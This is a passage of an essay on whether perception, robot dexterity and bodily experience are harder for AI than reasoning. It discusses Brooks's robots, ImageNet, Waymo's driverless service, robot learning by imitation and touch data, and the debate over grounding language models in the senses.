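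Over about ten years, researchers got Cog to turn its eyes towards moving objects, reach for them, turn a crank and play with a Slinky. In later experiments it poked objects to learn how they rolled. It never came near a small child's understanding, and the project ended around 2003. In 1997, partway through the project, Brooks published *From Earwigs to Humans*, whose title echoes Kirsh's. He acknowledged that robots of this kind had mostly imitated how insects walk and navigate, and that researchers had done very little work on handling objects.

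Cog is the closest thing to a direct test of the priority claim, but we can't tell from one laboratory's project whether the order of work was wrong or only the method. Brooks's team designed most of the early behaviours by hand, as symbolic programmers had done with their rules, and both approaches became unmanageable as the number of parts grew. A programme that started with perception and movement but relied on large-scale learning might have gone further, but nobody in the 1990s had the computing power or the data to try it.

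Brooks had also promised in 1990 that if his strategy failed to convince "the arm chair philosophers", it would at least change the world through engineering, and he did much better on this promise. That year he co-founded iRobot, which began selling the Roomba vacuum cleaner in 2002. The early Roomba cleaned a room much as Allen explored one, turning away from obstacles, following walls and setting off in new directions without a map. People bought tens of millions of Roombas. But a robot without a map cleans some patches of floor several times and misses others, and in 2015 iRobot introduced a model that used a camera to build a map.

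## How machine vision, driving and robots progressed compared with reasoning

Brooks's early robots used very little perception. Other researchers had been trying since the early 1960s to build machines that could recognise and handle ordinary objects. Their results are the best available test of the claim that perception and action make up most of the difficulty of human-level AI.

Research on robots began earlier than the argument about neglect suggests. By 1961 Heinrich Ernst, a doctoral student at MIT, had a computer-controlled arm and hand that could pick up blocks and stack them. Brooks writes in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that Shannon was Ernst's adviser and that Ernst also thanked Minsky for guidance. Shannon and Minsky were two of the four people who had proposed the Dartmouth meeting, held five years earlier.

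### A summer's work on vision

*The Summer Vision Project* (Papert, 1966) set out a plan to build "a significant part of a visual system" and divided the work among about ten people. Their program would split a picture into likely objects, likely background and "chaos", describe each region, and then name the objects by matching them with a list of known ones. The plan was only a little less naive than the popular story about it, in which MIT researchers thought computer vision so easy that they gave it to undergraduates as a summer project.

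In July the program was to handle balls, bricks and cylinders that had plain faces, did not overlap and appeared against a plain background. In August it would move on to objects such as cigarette packets with writing on them, and then to tools and cups.

To find a cylinder, the program would first group neighbouring points of similar colour and texture into regions. It would then trace the outline of each region and describe its pieces. The top of a cylinder has a smooth convex outline. The side has two parallel straight edges and two parallel curved edges, one convex and one concave. If the regions fitted this description, the program would report a cylinder.

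This method needs a programmer's description of every object and clean regions to compare with it. A cup may have its handle turned away, or a shadow may split its side into two regions that look like separate surfaces. The programmer has to add a rule for each such case. Papert's goal for July was close to what Roberts had already done with blocks, but recognising cups and tools in ordinary surroundings took the field more than forty years. Allowing a month for it was a clear case of the first-step fallacy.

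Robot builders could avoid the problem by simplifying what the robot had to look at. Shakey worked in specially prepared rooms with large, plain blocks. Moravec's Cart had to deal with ordinary clutter, and it took five hours to cross a room.

### Learned features and the ImageNet result

A feature is a measurement that helps to tell one thing from another, such as whether an edge is present. For decades programmers chose the features themselves. A simple edge detector, for example, multiplies three neighbouring brightness values by −1, 0 and 1 and adds the results. Suppose a row of pixels has the values

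10, 10, 10, 90, 90, 90

As the detector moves along the row, it gives 0, 80, 80, 0. The result is large where dark meets light and zero where the brightness is even.

A convolutional neural network learns its own numbers instead of using the hand-chosen −1, 0 and 1. It starts with random numbers and applies the same small set at every position in the image, so what it learns from a cat in one corner also works for a cat in the middle. A second layer does the same with the results of the first, and can respond to combinations of edges. Further layers combine those, and the last one gives each possible label a score. During training, a program compares the scores with the correct label, works out whether slightly raising or lowering each number in the network would reduce the error, and adjusts them all a little accordingly. After many photographs, the first layer usually contains edge detectors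 much like the hand-written one, and later layers contain features that no programmer thought of.

Kunihiko Fukushima described a network of this design in English in 1979, basing it on studies of the visual cortex in cats and monkeys. It became the standard method only in 2012, because of a competition called ImageNet. Programs trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs, then had to label new ones from a list of 1,000 categories. A program could give five answers for each photograph and failed if none was right.

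*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012) describes a network that Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained on two graphics cards and entered in that year's ImageNet image-recognition contest. The network failed to include the correct label among its five guesses for 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which used features that people had designed. By 2015 the best network's error rate was 3.6%. Andrej Karpathy had labelled a sample of the photographs himself, with an error rate of about 5%.

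This result counts against the claim that perception is harder for machines than reasoning. Machines matched people at naming objects around 2015, when no program could hold a sensible conversation on an arbitrary subject. This part of perception was therefore easier for machines than general reasoning, or at least it came first. It was also achieved with known ideas and faster chips, which is why *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* warns against assuming that robotics will stay hard.

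But naming objects is a small part of seeing. Many of the human errors on ImageNet came from fine distinctions, such as those between dog breeds. A one-year-old doesn't know any breeds but can tell which toy is within reach and which is behind the chair. A robot needs more than the correct label for a mug to locate its handle or detect whether there is coffee in it.

### Driving, from a good ride to a service

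Driving demands a lot of perception but little dexterity. A self-driving car has to judge distances and predict what everyone nearby is about to do, but it controls only the steering, the engine and the brakes, and its main task is to avoid touching anything.

In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Patel asked why self-driving cars had taken so long when the early demonstrations were so good. Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on them from 2017 to 2022, replied that a truck from Carnegie Mellon University was already driving itself on roads in 1986. In about 2014 he rode around Palo Alto in a car from Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. The ride was perfect, and he thought the technology was nearly ready.

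He now explains the delay as a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has the first nine. Reaching 99% takes about as much work again, and so does reaching 99.9%. He thinks his team got through two or three nines in five years at Tesla. A journey takes many decisions, and if each is right with probability p, the chance of making n decisions without a mistake is pⁿ. The table uses n = 100.

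| Decisions that are right | Journeys without a mistake |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99% |

If a ride involves about 100 decisions, a car that gets 99.9% of them right will give about nine out of ten visitors a ride without a mistake. At the same rate, a taxi service with 50,000 rides a day would have a mistake in nearly 5,000 of them. Karpathy estimates that each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99.9% to 99.99%, takes the same amount of work. That estimate may be too low, because the remaining mistakes come from increasingly rare situations, and after each step engineers need about ten times as much driving to see as many mistakes as before.

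Executives in the car and technology industries did not allow for this. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) lists twenty forecasts about self-driving cars that were current in 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and none of those had come true.

The service that Karpathy had thought was close now exists. By September 2026 Waymo was carrying the public in 14 cities, as Compton (2026) reported in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. That month it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California, about 51,000 a day. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, adds that Waymo's cars drive nearly half their miles there without a passenger. The fleet is still small, at roughly 4,000 cars according to Stumpf (2026) in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*.

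There is good evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers where they operate. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes serious enough to report to the police per million miles, while human drivers had 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers in independent safety study* (2026). In Austin, however, Waymo's rate was higher than the human one, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026).

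Waymo's own analysis is more recent and covers over 270 million miles in five cities, up to June 2026. It found 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes in the second group, which implies about three for its cars and about 58 for human drivers. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere between about 85% and 99%. Analysts have also objected that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped beforehand (Quartz, 2026).

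When a car's software can't determine what to do, it can request help from someone in a control centre, who looks at the car's camera images and sends an instruction. Waymo doesn't publish how often this happens. Brooks writes that people believe it happens every few miles, but that isn't a measurement. If they are right, a Waymo car travels about 780,000 miles between crashes that the police would record, but only a few miles between requests for help. Karpathy thinks companies have, in a sense, moved the driver out of passengers' sight, though he said he had no inside knowledge of Waymo.

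A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed how Waymo's cars rely on human helpers. The cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dead lights that day, and requests came in faster than staff could answer them. Waiting cars blocked junctions until Waymo suspended the service. Brooks (2026) reports in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that the company also stopped using freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents.

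Brooks encountered an empty Waymo on the steep street where he lives. It tried three times to squeeze past a FedEx truck while the driver was unloading Brooks's nine-foot delivery, which stuck out beyond the truck. Each time, Brooks walked straight at the car until it backed off. He thinks it did not detect the FedEx driver, which would be a failure of perception. But he says any human driver would have realised that the truck was not going to reverse down the hill, and would have turned round.

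That second failure, like the confusion at the dead traffic lights, has more to do with common sense than with vision. The cars' vision is good enough for them to have fewer crashes than people. Much of the help they still need from people is in interpreting unusual situations. If that counts as reasoning, some of the hardest remaining work in driving is reasoning.

### How a robot learns to fold a towel

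A robot that clears a table has to do what a car must never do, which is touch things. Most current systems learn this by imitation. An operator steers the robot through a task of 10 to 30 seconds, often by moving a second copy of its arms, and repeats it hundreds of times. A computer records what the cameras see and how the operator moves the arms. Training then adjusts a neural network to make this sum as small as possible over all the recorded moments:

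Σ (movement the network produces − movement the operator made)²

A network trained only on such recordings could do just one task. Developers therefore often start with a model already trained on images and text from the internet, and train it further on recordings from robots. The resulting vision-language-action model takes in the current camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction such as "put the mug in the sink", and produces the next short stretch of movement. Then it takes in new images and repeats the process. It learns what mugs and sinks look like from the internet data, and how to move from the operators' recordings.

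Patel suggested to Karpathy that other machines need not take as long to develop as self-driving cars did, because the car makers spent many years on basic perception, which developers can now get from a general model. Karpathy wasn't sure how much of that perception a general model really provides.

Learning by imitation has made some tasks possible that defeated earlier methods. Brooks cites Benjie Holson, a colleague at his company Robust.AI, who gives towels as an example. A towel can be crumpled in too many ways for anyone to write a rule for each, but a network can learn to tug at a corner and check whether the towel lies flat. Holson also lists the limits of such systems. The operator can't feel the forces at the robot's wrists or sense touch through its fingers, and can do little more with the fingers than open and close them. Movements are accurate to between one and three centimetres.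 These limits don't matter much for towels, but they would matter a great deal for threading a needle or doing up a shirt button.

Small errors can also add up. If the arm drifts slightly, it reaches a position that no operator recorded, so its next movement is more of a guess and may take it further away. A robot that gets each step right 99% of the time will still fail at most chores of a hundred steps, for the same reason as the car in the table.

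### Why nobody has a library of touch

Brooks mainly objects that current robot training uses the wrong data. Figure, a humanoid robot company, is training its robots on first-person video of people doing everyday tasks. Tesla has workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they fold T-shirts and pick things up. Neither method records force. A film of a hand holding an egg looks much the same whether the grip is gentle or about to break the shell.

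To show how much people rely on touch, Brooks describes two films from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, after an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, she fumbles, drops matches and takes about four times as long. A human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light pressure, including about 1,000 in each fingertip, and other nerves detect stretching, slipping and muscle tension.

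The experiment can also support the other side. Although the woman still had feeling in the rest of her hand and arm, unlike a robot that learns from video alone, she eventually lit the match with much less touch than normal. This suggests that a robot may not need all 17,000 sensors to be useful.

Data on touch are scarce partly because nobody has needed to store a touch and play it back, so there is no standard way of recording one and no archive comparable to the internet's text and pictures. Brooks compares robot hands with speech recognition, image labelling and language models, the three great successes of learning from raw examples. In each of these, he argues, engineers first put the data into a suitable form. Speech systems, for instance, cut sound into pieces of about 25 milliseconds and separate the frequencies in each, using techniques that telephone engineers had developed to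 carry voices over long distances. Cameras and writing likewise existed so that people could see or read things in another place and at another time. For now, researchers must collect touch data by having a person or a robot touch things, one at a time.

Some researchers are trying to record touch. Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT built a glove with a robot hand fixed to it, about ten centimetres from the wearer's own hand. The robot's fingers copy the wearer's and record what they touch, and the wearer feels some of the resistance at the joints. Brooks thinks this is progress but still far from capturing everything a person does.

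Brooks's conclusion that learning will fail without an understanding of touch is less secure than his account of the missing data, because it generalises from three cases. He also admits that the success of language models, which had no experience of anything but language, astonished him and most other researchers. A method might cope without good touch data in a way that is equally hard to foresee. Suction grippers already avoid the problem when picking items out of jumbled piles. They have become much better at this because the soft cup adapts to the object's shape and the robot only has to choose where to place the cup. Brooks thinks video may be enough to train them.

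### Brooks's forecasts

In 2018 Brooks predicted the earliest dates at which robots would acquire several household skills, and he has scored his predictions every year since. The last column combines his updates from January and mid-2026.

| Ability | Earliest date he gave | State in 2026, according to Brooks |
|---|---|---|
| Dexterous robot hands on general sale | 2030 | Very slow progress on hands with fingers |
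| Finding its way around almost any US home | 2026 in a laboratory, 2030 as a product | No laboratory demonstration |
| Helping elderly people to get out of bed, wash and use the toilet | 2028 | No reliable demonstration of even one of these |
| Carrying a parcel from a van to inside the front door | 2025 in a laboratory, 2028 in use | No plausible demonstration |

Brooks says that people called him a pessimist in 2018 and that he turned out to be too optimistic about much of this. His record is less impressive than it looks, though, because a forecast of "no earlier than 2028" can fail only if somebody succeeds sooner. One of his forecasts arguably failed this way. He had predicted that a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points would arrive no earlier than 2032. By January 2025 he conceded that Waymo had something that "looks and feels like this" in San Francisco,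 but he does not count it as a miss because the service uses remote helpers and limits where its cars will stop.

His newest forecast is that the dexterity of robots in actual use "will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". This will be hard to score, because he adds that dexterity could improve markedly by then and still be pathetic. He also has a commercial interest, since his company Robust.AI sells warehouse robots on wheels, and investors have asked him why he bothers when humanoids will soon take over the work. But he has more experience of selling robots than almost anyone. iRobot has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes, and a later company of his sold thousands of humanoid robots without legs to factories.

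Humanoid makers disagree about the robots' prospects. Figure argues that a robot with a human shape can learn directly from video of people because it sees and moves from the same position as they do. One chief executive has predicted humanoids in 10% of American households by 2030. Others are closer to Brooks's view. In December 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* quoted Pras Velagapudi, the chief technology officer of Agility Robotics, as saying that his company was still trying to work out how to make a humanoid that does useful work. Kaan Dogrusoz, who runs Weave Robotics, compared humanoids to the Newton, Apple's failed handheld computer of the 1990s, and said they were the right idea but the technology was not good enough yet.

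### Mathematics and research over the same period

Reasoning has progressed much faster in the past two years. The best AI score on Tier 4, the hardest part of the FrontierMath benchmark, was about 5% when Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025. In September 2026 it reached 97.6%, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

A month later AI settled problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the best answer to certain hard problems. Scott Aaronson discusses it in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). OpenAI's models also proved the local smoothing conjecture, a question from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), the models found the proof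 on 18 October and had a computer-checkable version the next day.

Results on everyday research are more modest. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of the tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

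By Karpathy's measure, these agents have not reached their first nine, and a car that failed at half its journeys would never leave the test track. Yet they are already useful, because a researcher can throw a failed attempt away. In mathematics the advantage is greater still. If a model has only a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one proof in 300 attempts is

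1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

and a proof checker can pick out the good one. A robot can't drop 299 plates to find the right way of carrying the 300th. Some of the gap between mathematics and housework therefore comes from the price of failure, and would exist even if the two were equally difficult to learn.

The speed of recent progress is also a poor guide to how hard the whole problem is. The next table compares the dates of early demonstrations with the dates when machines roughly matched or outperformed people.

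| Ability | Early demonstration | Matched people | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing chess | 1957 | 1997 | 40 |
| Driving in mapped cities, with remote help | 1986 | By 2024 | 38 |
| Naming objects in pictures | 1963, with blocks | About 2015 | 52 |
| Proving important new theorems | 1956, with elementary logic | 2026 | 70 |
| Handling everyday objects | 1961, with blocks | Not yet | At least 65 |

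The starting dates and the choice of what counts as matching people are somewhat arbitrary, but the table doesn't show that reasoning progressed faster than vision or driving. Proving theorems, the task AI began with, took longer than recognising objects or driving. Comparing chess with vision in 1997 gave good reason to believe that perception is harder for machines than reasoning, but comparing theorem proving with vision in 2026 does not.

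The claim now holds mainly for handling objects. Machines see well enough for many purposes, and on familiar roads they drive more safely than people, but they are still far from handling unfamiliar objects as a child does. This is partly because of the hands themselves. Brooks says no one has built jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industry, and the most common robot hand is still a pair of parallel jaws, a design from the 1960s.

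The companies' demonstrations give some indication of whether a humanoid's body or its control system is at fault. According to Brooks, a person controls humanoids remotely when they handle objects in front of an audience, and as of January 2026 the makers' plans for robots in homes also relied on remote operators. If an operator can do a chore with the robot's arms and cameras, the body is good enough for that chore and the control system is at fault. Operators also fail at jobs that depend on feeling how hard one is pressing, such as steadying an old man as he gets out of the bath, so better AI alone would not help with those.

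## Whether systems trained on text need senses or a body

Dreyfus thought that reasoning the way people do depends on having a body, and Brooks reached a similar view. Large language models, neural networks that learn mainly by predicting text, are the best test of that idea so far. AI systems with no experience of handling objects, most of them language models, have proved famous conjectures, while robots still struggle to handle coffee cups.

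The claim that systems trained on text need senses or a body has at least three versions. One is that a word means nothing to a system unless something links it to the senses. Another is that nobody can gain common sense about how everyday things behave without acting on them. A more modest version is that text may be enough in the end, but a learner with rich sensory data needs far less text.

If a model trained on text gives good advice on getting a piano up a staircase, that is evidence against the claim that common sense requires perception or a body. Someone could still deny that the model knows what "piano" means, and the model may have needed many thousands of times as much language as a child hears.

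### A dictionary in an unknown language

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Stevan Harnad asked readers to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more unknown words. Someone who already speaks another language might manage it, as scholars have deciphered ancient scripts, because they know the world the writers lived in. Harnad thought it was impossible for someone with no first language. He argued that a symbolic AI program is in that position, since it manipulates symbols by their shapes and only its users know what they stand for.

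Harnad's solution was to build meaning up from the senses. The system first stores copies of the shapes that horses cast on the eye, so it can judge how alike two views are. It then learns which features distinguish horses from donkeys, and attaches the name "horse" to anything with the right features. Harnad suggested a neural network for learning the features. Once "horse" and "stripes" are both linked to the senses in this way, the system can learn the word "zebra" from the sentence "a zebra is a horse with stripes". So even in Harnad's scheme, a system can learn many words from other words, as long as it has learned some through the senses.

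*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) notes that Harnad's argument was aimed only at symbolic AI. A language model instead turns each word into a long list of numbers, and training adjusts the lists so that words used in similar ways get similar numbers. These numbers are not arbitrary the way a Chinese character's shape is, but a model trained only on text still gets them from other words, so Harnad's question about how symbols get their meaning still applies.

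Harnad (2024) argues in *Language Writ Large* that a model trained only on text doesn't understand. He is surprised by what ChatGPT can do and says nobody really understands how it does it. But he still holds that learning from words depends on somebody having learned through the senses, and that understanding a sentence also feels like something. He distinguishes a test in which a machine only has to converse like a person from a harder one in which it must also act among objects like a person.

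On this view, no score on a written test could show that a model understands, so the mathematical results of 2026 do not refute the claim about meaning. But this also makes the claim much less useful for forecasting, because a model could do everything that people do at a keyboard without its words meaning anything in Harnad's sense.

### Thinking without ever having sensed anything

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2024) challenges the argument that language models can't think because they have no senses and genuine thought requires them. He focuses on the second premise. He imagines a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never been able to sense anything, even its own body. It might start with simple sums and eventually prove that there are infinitely many primes.

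Chalmers argues that if we can coherently imagine a being that can think but not sense, such a being is possible unless something about the nature of thought rules it out. He considers several candidates, such as the theory that all concepts are built from sensory experience and the theory that all thinking involves the body. In each case, he finds it plausible that the theory holds for some thought, but much less plausible that it holds for all thought. For example, fully grasping "red" may require having seen it, but grasping "two" doesn't seem to require any particular sensory experience.

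A pure thinker would also not fully grasp "loud", "painful" or "dancing", and would know space only as mathematics describes it. If it could read and write, it would gain a great deal. It could think about Barack Obama, for example, because the name would have reached it through a chain of people that began with Obama himself.

This shows at most that thought without senses is possible, not that anyone can build a system that thinks without them. Chalmers says he has answered only one objection to the claim that language models think, and has not shown that they do. He also believes that a person born without working senses would very likely never develop the ability to think. So even if thought in general doesn't require senses, a learner may need them to begin thinking.

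Models that learn from text alone can test whether reasoning needs senses. Most leading models now also train on images, so their successes are not a clean test. But DeepSeekMath-V2, a Chinese model released in November 2025, takes only text, and it solved five of the six problems of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. One of the five was in geometry, which Chalmers had been unsure a being without senses could follow, so text had evidently given the model enough to start from.

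Images also seem to add little to reasoning in words. Chalmers reports that when OpenAI gave GPT-4 standardised tests such as law exams, the versions with and without the ability to process images usually scored the same or nearly so. He also cites work by the computational linguist Ellie Pavlick and others, in which models trained on text alone arranged colours and directions in almost the same pattern as models trained on both text and images.

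### Colour for people who have never seen it

People born blind can show how far language makes up for a missing sense. Blind people in a Johns Hopkins University study understood that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why, according to the National Eye Institute (2021). This contradicts an old intuition, going back to the philosopher John Locke, that a blind person could learn that tomatoes are red but would miss any deeper understanding of colour. *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, notes that many blind people also know that red is closer to orange than to green. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* reports that blind and sighted adults give virtually the same answers when they judge the similarity in meaning between words such as "sparkle" and "glimpse".

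Blind people's knowledge of how things look does not fully match that of sighted people. In one experiment, 20 blind and 20 sighted adults ranked animals by size and height and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour. The two groups did equally well on most of these tasks, according to the magazine Inverse, but *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* emphasises the differences. Both groups judged elephants and rhinos larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted group judged bears larger than cows. In another study, most blind participants could name the colours of fruit and vegetables, but they did not use colour when sorting the foods into groups.

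A trace of this appears even in judgements that have no right answer. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people blind from an early age also think of red as heavier than yellow, but less strongly than sighted people do. People apparently learn much of the association through language, and seeing strengthens it.

These studies count against the idea that words for visible things mean nothing to people who can't see. They don't show that senses are unnecessary, because blind people can still touch, hear and move. A blind child can hold a banana while somebody talks about its colour, which a model trained only on text can't do.

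### How models rate flowers and justice

Several experiments have compared what people and language models associate with words. The largest, *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025, *Nature Human Behaviour*), asked four models to rate about 4,400 English words that more than 4,000 people had rated in two earlier projects. Some questions, such as how exciting or pleasant a word is, did not mention the body. Others asked how much a thing is experienced through each of six senses, or through actions of five parts of the body. The models at first replied that they had no body, so the researchers asked how human beings experience each thing.

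Two people never agree completely on such ratings, so Xu and colleagues judged models against the level of agreement between individual people. The table shows the number of scales on which a model's agreement with people was not measurably lower than that level.

| Type of rating | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 together |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion, size, concreteness and similar | 7 of 7 | 9 of 21 |
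| Senses | 4 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
| Bodily actions | 2 of 5 | 0 of 15 |

The models did worst on the body, as we would expect if the dependence claim were true. But GPT-4, which had no sense of touch, agreed with individual people about touch and hand actions more closely than those people agreed with one another. It did much worse on sound.

Unlike GPT-3.5, GPT-4 was trained on images, and its ratings improved most on scales closely related to vision. How closely a scale was related to vision accounted for about 70% of the differences in improvement. Ratings for touch also improved, perhaps because people can often see what something would feel like. In the same comparison between Google's two models, the relation to vision accounted for only 26% of the differences. The newer models also differed from the older ones in ways that the companies have not published, so training on images may not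 explain all of the improvement.

All four models date from 2023, and ratings test only a narrow ability. A model may give a wrong rating for how much people use their torsos when they deal with flowers and still correctly explain how to arrange a bouquet.

A small amount of extra training also narrows the gap. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, trained GPT-4o-mini further on human ratings of about 2,400 words. They measured how closely the model's similarities among 1,572 English words matched the human pattern, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. The score rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised the English score to 0.58. Although the Dutch ratings covered only the senses, the score for bodily actions also rose, from 0.11 to 0.35.

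The model had probably learned much of the relevant information from text already, and training on ratings taught it to use that information. If it had merely memorised ratings, training in one language should not have helped so much in another. This transfer had limits, since training on the same subject in a question-and-answer format hardly improved the model's ratings.

### What models leave unsaid

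Newer models encode more about the senses than their answers to open-ended questions show. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models for four properties or situations that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns. For "art", a person might mention a colourful painting, a favourite concert or a feeling of awe. The researchers sorted the answers into four types: senses and movement, feelings, social life, and associations with other words. They then checked whether the models used each type for the same nouns as people did.

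The best model's answers had a correlation of 0.38 with people's, while the answers of two groups of people would have a correlation of about 0.97. Models gave too many word associations and too few feelings, and larger models did no better than smaller ones. The people had answered in German and the models in English, which might explain some of the gap. But a second experiment with 235 English words gave almost the same result, 0.37 compared with 0.92.

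Chlapanis and colleagues then had the models rate 751 nouns directly, on scales such as colour, emotion and morality. The best model reached 0.76, against 0.87 for people, and larger models did better. So models can rate how strongly a word is connected with feeling, but they seldom mention feelings unless asked.

Part of the gap between models and people may come from the extra training companies use to make models useful assistants, rather than from the lack of a body. Versions without this training were moderately closer to people. The ability to process images did not close the gap.

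The dependence claim still looks strong on a strict reading, in which "human-like" means thinking of the same things people think of. These results matter for that reading, but they have little bearing on whether a model reasons correctly, since a lawyer doesn't need to picture a courtroom to apply a statute.

### Experience at second hand

One reply to all these experiments is that text already describes bodily experience. People who have burned their tongues have written about hot soup, and a model learns from what they wrote. Chalmers calls this an indirect sort of sensory grounding, while Harnad accepts the same facts but calls the model's knowledge parasitic.

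The reply is that the machine does not need senses of its own, although somebody had to have senses for there to be any text to learn from. Whether the machine needs them is the part that matters to someone trying to build human-level AI, because the text already exists.

However, what a model can learn from other people's experience depends on what they wrote down. Xu and colleagues suggest that models do worst on bodily actions partly because people seldom describe them. Text therefore contains the least information about the subject that gives robots the most trouble. For example, recipe writers may tell the cook to knead dough until it is smooth, but they hardly ever explain how hard to push.

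### Common sense from reading

Mitchell based her case for the body on research about people. The brain regions that control thinking are richly connected to those that control the senses and movement. Everyday language is full of physical metaphors, as when people "grasp" an idea or prices "rise". Children learn by handling things and dealing with other people. Mitchell compared neural networks to a brain in a vat, which takes in data without acting on the world. In her workshop talk, which Millhouse and colleagues summarise, she called it a fallacy to think that machine learning could extract common sense from data "without substantial interaction with the world".

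This is good evidence about how people acquire common sense, but weaker evidence about machines, which may acquire it differently. Mitchell said only that it was unclear whether intelligence could be separated from a body. Models have since learned from text to give sensible answers to a very wide range of everyday questions. Many now also learn by taking actions on a computer, the kind of environment Etzioni proposed for his software robots. So Mitchell could be right that common sense requires interaction, even if it doesn't require a body.

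Questions in words are a poor test of common sense about objects, because a model may have read the answer. Researchers at Meta therefore published a test in June 2025 that uses pairs of short videos. The two videos are almost identical, but the same question has a different correct answer for each. A model gets credit only if it answers both correctly, so someone who guesses between two answers will succeed

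½ × ½ = 25%

of the time. People scored 92.9%, and the best openly available model scored 40.2%. On another test from Meta that month, models had to tell possible events from impossible ones, such as an object that vanishes behind a screen. Most did little better than chance.

Those models had trained on huge numbers of images, so a form of vision had not been enough. This could be because common sense about objects requires interaction, or because nobody had yet trained models well on video. The scores are eighteen months old, and models mastered the hardest FrontierMath problems in less time than that, so the scores don't indicate what future models will be unable to do.

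### The data that reaches a child's eyes

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, is the best-known researcher to argue that text is too poor a source to learn from. He and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote in 2022, in a passage Chalmers quotes, that the common sense of language models is "skin deep". In March 2024 LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, supported the point with a calculation.

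A large language model at that time trained on about 10¹³ tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At two bytes each, this comes to

10¹³ tokens × 2 bytes = 2 × 10¹³ bytes

A person reading for twelve hours a day would need about 100,000 years to get through it. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds. The two optic nerves have about a million fibres each, and LeCun assumed that each fibre carries ten bytes a second. The child's eyes have then delivered

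58 million seconds × 2 million fibres × 10 bytes ≈ 10¹⁵ bytes

or about fifty times as much as the model's text.

The ratio depends heavily on the assumptions. In later talks LeCun assumed one byte a second for each fibre and counted about 10¹⁴ bytes of text, which makes the amounts of visual data and text roughly equal. Erdil holds that models already learn from far more data than any person receives. He and LeCun disagree only if a byte from the eyes is worth as much as a byte of text.

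A byte of visual input almost certainly doesn't teach as much as a byte of text. By LeCun's first estimate, a baby who stares at the ceiling for an hour receives 72 billion bytes and learns next to nothing from most of them. The sentence "the stove is hot" takes 16 bytes and can keep a child from getting burned. LeCun replies that repetition is useful, because a learner can only discover how the world works by predicting one part of it from another, which is impossible if nothing is predictable. That is a fair point, but it means that counting bytes can't settle the matter.

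Blind children are harder for LeCun to explain, because they receive none of the 10¹⁵ bytes of visual data and still learn to talk and reason. This shows that vision isn't essential for either. But blind children have touch and hearing, so it doesn't show that a child could learn these things without any rich sensory data.

The efficiency version of the claim holds up fairly well. No child needs 100,000 years of reading, and Xu and colleagues also conclude that learning about the world from language alone is inefficient. It is less clear whether children learn faster because their data are richer or because, as Erdil believes, the brain has a better way of learning. The comparison between the two versions of GPT-4 seems to favour Erdil's explanation, since images helped so little. But OpenAI added the images to an enormous amount of text, and they might help far more if the model had as little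 language to learn from as a child does.

### Learning to predict from video

LeCun wants machines to learn a world model, an internal model that predicts what will happen next and what an action would change. He objects to the obvious training method, predicting the next frame of a video pixel by pixel, because he thinks most pixels show details that are unpredictable and unimportant, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree in the wind.

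He proposes predicting a summary instead. One neural network turns the visible part of a video into a list of numbers, and a second uses that list to predict the list for a part the program has hidden. Training minimizes the difference between the predicted and actual lists. Prediction would be trivial if the first network produced the same list for every video, so the program discourages this by computing the actual list with an older, slowly changing copy of that network.

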